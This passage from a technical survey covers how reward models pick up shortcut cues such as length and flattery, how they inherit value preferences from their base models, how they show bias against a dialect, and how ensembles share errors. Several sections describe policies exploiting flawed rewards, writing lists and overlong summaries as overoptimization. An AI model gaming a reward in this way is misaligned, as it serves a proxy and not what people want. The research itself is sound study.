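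Length explains only a small part of the text-only models' accuracy. The preferred answer was longer in 31.5% of POVID pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, but the models remained almost as accurate when Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the test pairs by length. A developer who removes the one cue they know about can therefore leave many others in the data.

### What the remedies cost in labels

The remedies differ in how many new judgments they need and in what they assume about the encoder and the data.

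| Remedy | New labels | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Add counterexamples | from none to half of the training set, depending on the encoder | the developer knows the cue |
| Rewrite rejected answers to include the cue | no human labels, but a language model writes the new answers | the rewriting adds no cue of its own |
| Give more weight to pairs where the cue fails | none | the dataset contains such pairs |
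| Retrain only the last layer | a balanced set | the encoder represents the wanted feature |
| Build pairs that differ in one fact | one edit per pair | the edits resemble real errors |

Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to add a cue to the rejected answer in pairs where neither answer had it. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs and other preference data. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the original models' preference for these two cues was no stronger than people's.

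The way the pairs are built makes overcorrection likely. In every new pair, the worse answer has the cue and the better one doesn't, so a rule that rejects any answer with the cue fits all of them. GPT-4o also rewrote only the worse answer, so signs of its rewriting could become a cue as well. The models' preferences shifted considerably, but their average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench hardly changed.

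Li, Wen and colleagues trained a text-only reward model alongside the main one and multiplied the main model's loss on each pair by

$$\frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{main}}+L_{\text{text}}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ and $L_{\text{main}}$ are the two models' Bradley–Terry losses on that pair. If the text-only model is right and confident, with a loss of 0.1, and the main model's loss is 0.3, the pair gets a weight of 0.25. If the text-only model is wrong, with a loss of 1.5, and the main model's loss is 0.5, the weight is 0.75. Accuracy on other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the models' own datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. This method needs no new labels and no description of the cue, but it can only emphasize counterexamples that the data already contain.

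Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps an encoder that may have learned from biased data and fits a new head on a small balanced set. For the twenty answers, a balanced set would contain equal numbers of long correct, short correct, long wrong and short wrong answers. Length would then no longer predict the label, so a head that starts from zero weights would put weight only on correctness.

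Retraining a linear head on a length-balanced set works only if the head can read correctness from the encoder's features. Otherwise accuracy on that set stays near 50%, because balancing removes the length cue without supplying another. Low accuracy after retraining therefore reveals a missing feature that high accuracy on the original data had hidden. The results of Warstadt and colleagues are encouraging, since their models often had the linguistic feature without using it.

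The balanced set also grows quickly with the number of cues. Balancing one yes-or-no cue against the label takes four combinations, and balancing the five cues that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested takes 64. With ten answers per combination, that is 640 labels, more than some of the labeling budgets for the reward itself.

Pairs that differ in one fact avoid much of this problem. If two answers are the same except for one number, their feature vectors differ little in length or style, so a Bradley–Terry step can't put much weight on those features. Li, Fan and colleagues made similar pairs by swapping words in captions, but a head trained on such pairs learns only the kinds of error that the edits imitate.

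### Checking the choice

Held-out accuracy can't reveal a wrong choice of feature if the held-out examples share the ambiguity. A head that scores answers by length would get 100% on any number of new answers like the original twenty. The error may show only when the reward model selects among answers. Li, Wen and colleagues used their RLHF-V reward model, which was 87% accurate on its own held-out pairs, to pick the best of 64 answers on MM-Vet, a test of visual question answering. The chosen answers scored 39.9, compared with 43.4 for answers produced without selection. With the reweighted loss, the score after selection was 44.5.

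Some checks need few or no new labels. A developer can train the same predictor without information that ought to matter, such as the image or the question, and compare the accuracies. To test for a suspected cue, Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 pairs and 300 human judgments. Shuffling examples from the same source into a new test set would not reveal whether a predictor ignores relevant information or relies on such a cue. Even a separate benchmark may not reveal these problems. Li, Fan and colleagues found that two heads with nearly equal scores favored different kinds of answer.

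These findings narrow the claim that pretraining makes reward prediction label-efficient. A few labels are enough when the pretrained features make the wanted distinction easier to use than competing ones, or when the labels include enough cases that separate them. Accuracy that rises quickly with more labels and levels off high doesn't establish either condition, because an easy shortcut can produce the same curve. For example, a reward model given no images reached 99.5% accuracy on POVID.

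## Errors that reward models inherit from their base model

A pretrained encoder reduces the number of labels a reward model needs by determining how the model generalizes in cases the labels don't settle, and it may do so in ways the developer did not intend. Reward models can learn to rely on length and other surface cues from the labels, because these cues correlate with annotators' choices. Other preferences come from the base model, so two reward models trained on the same labels can disagree if their base models differ.

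### Scoring every token as an answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such preferences in ten open reward models by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This finds the best and worst one-token answers without sampling. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 family have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and had trained on the same preferences, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and the one built on Llama to forms of "freedom".

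In a follow-up to the 2025 study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) report that the choice of base model explained about 27% of the variance in pairwise differences between the ten rankings ($R^2=0.27$). That figure probably overstates what the base model explains on its own. The 2025 study also ran a regression that included how close two models stood on the RewardBench leaderboard. The coefficient was 0.69 for leaderboard closeness and only 0.05 for the base model, and together they explained 80% of the variance. Three of the four Gemma-based models were also among the top five on the leaderboard, so ten models are too few to separate the two influences.

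### Agency and communion

For the follow-up, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words by the values they express. Agency words concern a person's own goals, such as "success" and "skills". Communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The researchers wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half covered every combination of three adjectives, three phrases such as "of all time" and three ways of requesting a single word. They scored only the dictionary's nouns, to save computation, and recorded the median rank of each group.

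When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ranks were normally distributed, a rank drawn from the group with the higher average would exceed one drawn from the other group about 61% of the time.

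The difference was clearer among the highest-ranked tokens, which matter most for a policy that searches for high reward. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, so they favored agency only relative to Gemma-based models.

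A second dictionary covered five moral concerns. For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the care difference reversed with negative prompts. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher even as answers to "the worst thing", which suggests that some of these differences reflect a preference for certain words rather than for the values they name.

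This survey can't separate the effect of the base model from the effect of size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion weights, while none of the six Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the base models themselves and then trained their own reward models.

### An implicit reward from two language models

If reward models inherit the difference, the language models they start from should show it too. Christian and colleagues measured the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for negative prompts. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and those with only general pretraining. Instruction tuning therefore can't be the only source, although it may change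 the size of the difference.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. The implicit reward in direct preference optimization is a log-ratio between a model after and before training. Under mild conditions, any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ define a similar reward, the one that would turn the first into the second, even if neither came from the other. The raw ratio is a poor measure, however, because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write. Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR):

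$$\text{MWLR}=\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p),\qquad p=\pi_1(y\mid x),\quad q=\pi_2(y\mid x).$$

Suppose Gemma gives a fragment of computer code a probability of $10^{-12}$ and Llama gives it $10^{-8}$. The log-ratio is 9.2, but the MWLR is about $5 \times 10^{-8}$. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.05 and Llama gives it 0.40, the log-ratio is 2.1 and the MWLR is 0.47.

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and tested whether eight candidate measures could recover those words. The MWLR and one other measure did best under both prompt formats. Of these two, they chose the MWLR because swapping the two models changes only its sign.

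The table gives MWLR scores for the "greatest thing ever" prompt. A positive score means Llama 3.2 3B favors the token more than Gemma does.

| Gemma 2 model compared with Llama 3.2 3B | "Freedom" | "Love" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.89 |
| 9B | 0.83 | −0.62 | 1.45 |
| 27B | 1.29 | −0.64 | 1.94 |

Christian and colleagues compared all 21 combinations of three Gemma models and seven Llama models with 1 to 70 billion weights. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every combination. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model.

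This growth doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have stronger values. Llama's probability for "Freedom" is the same in all three rows of the table, so the score rises only because the larger Gemma models give that word less probability. A model that puts more probability on one answer puts less on the others, which would raise the MWLR even if the words stayed in the same order. The comparison also concerns language models that write answers, so it doesn't show that reward models built on the larger versions differ more.

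### Identical labels on different base models

The strongest evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Both models had the same data, Bradley–Terry loss and settings, including rank-32 LoRA updates and two passes over the data. The researchers saved a copy every 1,000 steps and scored every token in the vocabulary as a response to the "greatest thing ever" prompt. They added Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B in an exploratory extension.

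| Base models | Training pairs | Difference in agency and communion ranks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 from Unified Feedback | remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 from Skywork | smaller than at the start, but remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 from Unified Feedback | largely gone |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 from Unified Feedback | remains |
| Llama and Gemma, with the text regularizer | more than 630,000 from several sources | large |

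In the Skywork run, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed through the fourth and then stayed about level. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". Each step used 16 pairs, so by step 4,000 the models had trained on 64,000 pairs and hadn't yet finished their first pass through the data. The gap stopped narrowing while the models were still training on new labels. This makes it harder to conclude that 100,000 pairs would generally be enough, since the run that nearly closed the gap used a different dataset.

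The Qwen results are also evidence against a fixed number. Qwen favored communion even more than Gemma did, and with Skywork data its distance from the other two didn't shrink at all. The large gap in the last row, for Yang and colleagues' regularized models, is what one would expect if their method preserves inherited preferences along with pretrained features. But these models also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the regularizer's effect.

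So many labels are probably necessary because few of them bear on the inherited preference, although Christian and colleagues didn't test this. In the theory for linear rewards, comparisons reduce error only in directions in which the paired answers differ. Preference datasets for chatbots mostly compare answers to practical requests, and few of these pairs set independence against friendship. If one pair in a hundred did, 100,000 pairs would contain only 1,000 relevant ones. A reward model trained on them could reach its best held-out accuracy long before its inherited preference changed, because few of the held-out pairs would test that preference either.

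The experiment covers only small models, one pair of values and, for the training curves, one prompt. Other values may need more or fewer labels. Christian and colleagues also kept the learning rate fixed, and a larger one might have moved the models away from their starting points sooner. They didn't train a policy on any of these rewards, so the effect on a chatbot's longer answers is unknown. The 2025 study did search for high-scoring multi-token answers with one reward model and found similar patterns, including "LOVE" near the top.

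Two other studies fit the idea that early preferences last. Murthy and colleagues (2026), whose concurrent work Christian and colleagues cite, tracked how language models trade off values during training on human feedback. The differences between base models were largest at the start of training and shrank but did not disappear. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) examined Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, before and after fine-tuning on example answers. The fine-tuned model was biased on 35.8% of prompts and the pretrained one on 17.8%, so fine-tuning also adds biases. Biases that ranked deeper on the paper's measure were more likely to favor the same answer as the pretrained model.

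### Comparing reward models with people

A difference between Llama and Gemma doesn't show which is wrong, or whether "love" or "freedom" is a mistake at all. To compare reward models with people, the 2025 study by Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things, people and ideas taken from Wikipedia. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons of some 7,500 items. The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while five of the ten reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first.

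The reward models agreed with one another much more than with the volunteers. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the volunteers. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and they saw images that the models did not, which may explain part of the difference.

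A more troubling difference was that the volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers suspect that training for harmlessness caused this, because terms for minority groups appear often in the answers that annotators reject. If so, the error comes from the preference labels, and a different base model wouldn't remove it.

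Other audits also suggest that some errors come from the labels. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) added short phrases naming a race or gender to the text that reward models scored. How the scores changed depended on the preference dataset, and augmenting the training data reduced the bias. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models' opinions on controversial topics poorly matched those of several demographic groups and that the models could reward stereotypes. Prompts asking for a particular group's views didn't fully correct this.

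Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a dialect of English. They translated 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench using rules checked by speakers of the dialect, then measured how often each model still picked the better answer. Every model did worse on the translated pairs, by 4 points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, where a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model preferred a refusal when the request was in mainstream English but an answer revealing the PIN when it was in the dialect.

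All 17 models scored the mainstream version of an answer higher than its machine translation into the other dialect. Results were mixed on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts in the two dialects, with only six models favoring mainstream English. The machine translations may have sounded unnatural, which would lower their scores for reasons other than dialect. The human-written test is also imperfect because the models scored those texts without a prompt.

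The base model doesn't explain the pattern in this audit. Four of the reward models are built on Llama 3, and their accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. On the human-written texts, one of the four clearly favored mainstream English and another favored the dialect by about the same margin. Most of that difference must come from the different preference data and training methods their developers used. The base model may still contribute to the average drop, since the dialect is probably rare in pretraining data, but Mire and colleagues didn't compare base models under identical training.

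### Ensembles with different pretraining seeds

Developers often look for a reward model's errors by training several models and checking where they disagree. This works only if the models make different errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether shared pretraining makes the errors alike. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

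The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out labels. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more when used to select answers. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. When a model chose an answer as the best, other models from the same pretraining run also rated it highly, but models from different runs rated it significantly lower. Reward models with the same pretraining thus overestimate the same answers.

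Eisenstein and colleagues then averaged the scores of five reward models and used the average to choose the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model judged whether the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for five with different pretraining. The judge was trained on the same preferences as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. A prompted language model that hadn't seen those preferences also rated the ensembles' choices higher on this task, but during reinforcement learning it detected more overoptimization than the first judge.

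The ensembles of five pretraining runs still made errors that their members had in common:

- Policies trained to be helpful began writing lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data contained lists, but the share rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied more from the source.
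- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

The preference for lists is the most interesting case for inheritance, because the labels didn't favor lists. It could come from the web text that all five pretraining runs shared, but it could also arise when the reward models score answers unlike any in their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues favor the second explanation for these failures in general. They point out that ensembles detect uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that the models in an ensemble tend to make the same predictions far from the training data.

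### What disagreement can detect

A simple calculation shows why the source of the errors matters. Suppose a reward model's error is the sum of three independent parts: one common to every model, with variance 0.2; one that depends on the pretraining run, with variance 0.5; and one that depends on the fine-tuning run, with variance 0.3.

| Reward | Variance of the error | Average variance between members |
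|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.00 | – |
| Average of five fine-tuning runs on one base model | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Average of five different pretraining runs | 0.36 | 0.80 |

The five fine-tuning runs agree closely, but their average keeps all of the error from pretraining. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust this ensemble more than the other, although its error variance is twice as large. In both ensembles, the disagreement among members doesn't reveal the error they share. This may be why penalizing disagreement helped little in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average did slightly better than the plain average for smaller models on summaries, but generally about the same.

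Five Llama-based reward models with different fine-tuning seeds would probably all rank "freedom" high, so comparing them would not reveal the inherited preference. Adding reward models built on Gemma and Qwen would reveal it. This also takes much less compute than pretraining the same model five times, and it varies the training text and architecture as well as the seed.

Combining reward models from different families may still leave shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and also when they were individually more accurate. If reward models behave similarly, disagreement between them will become a less reliable sign of error as base models improve. The ten reward models in the 2025 token search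 came from two families, and comparing them with each other would not reveal the ways they all differed from the EloEverything volunteers.

Disagreement between reward models built on different base model families is most useful for deciding where to collect human comparisons. If a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model rank the same two answers in opposite orders, at least one of them doesn't match what people want, and a label on that pair provides information that ordinary preference data may lack. Finding errors that all the models share instead requires tests whose correct outcome is known in advance. Mire and colleagues' translated pairs are one example, because a change of dialect shouldn't change which answer is better. In another such test, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that strong reward models change their scores when an answer moves to a different position in a list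 of options. Developers can run that test without new human labels.
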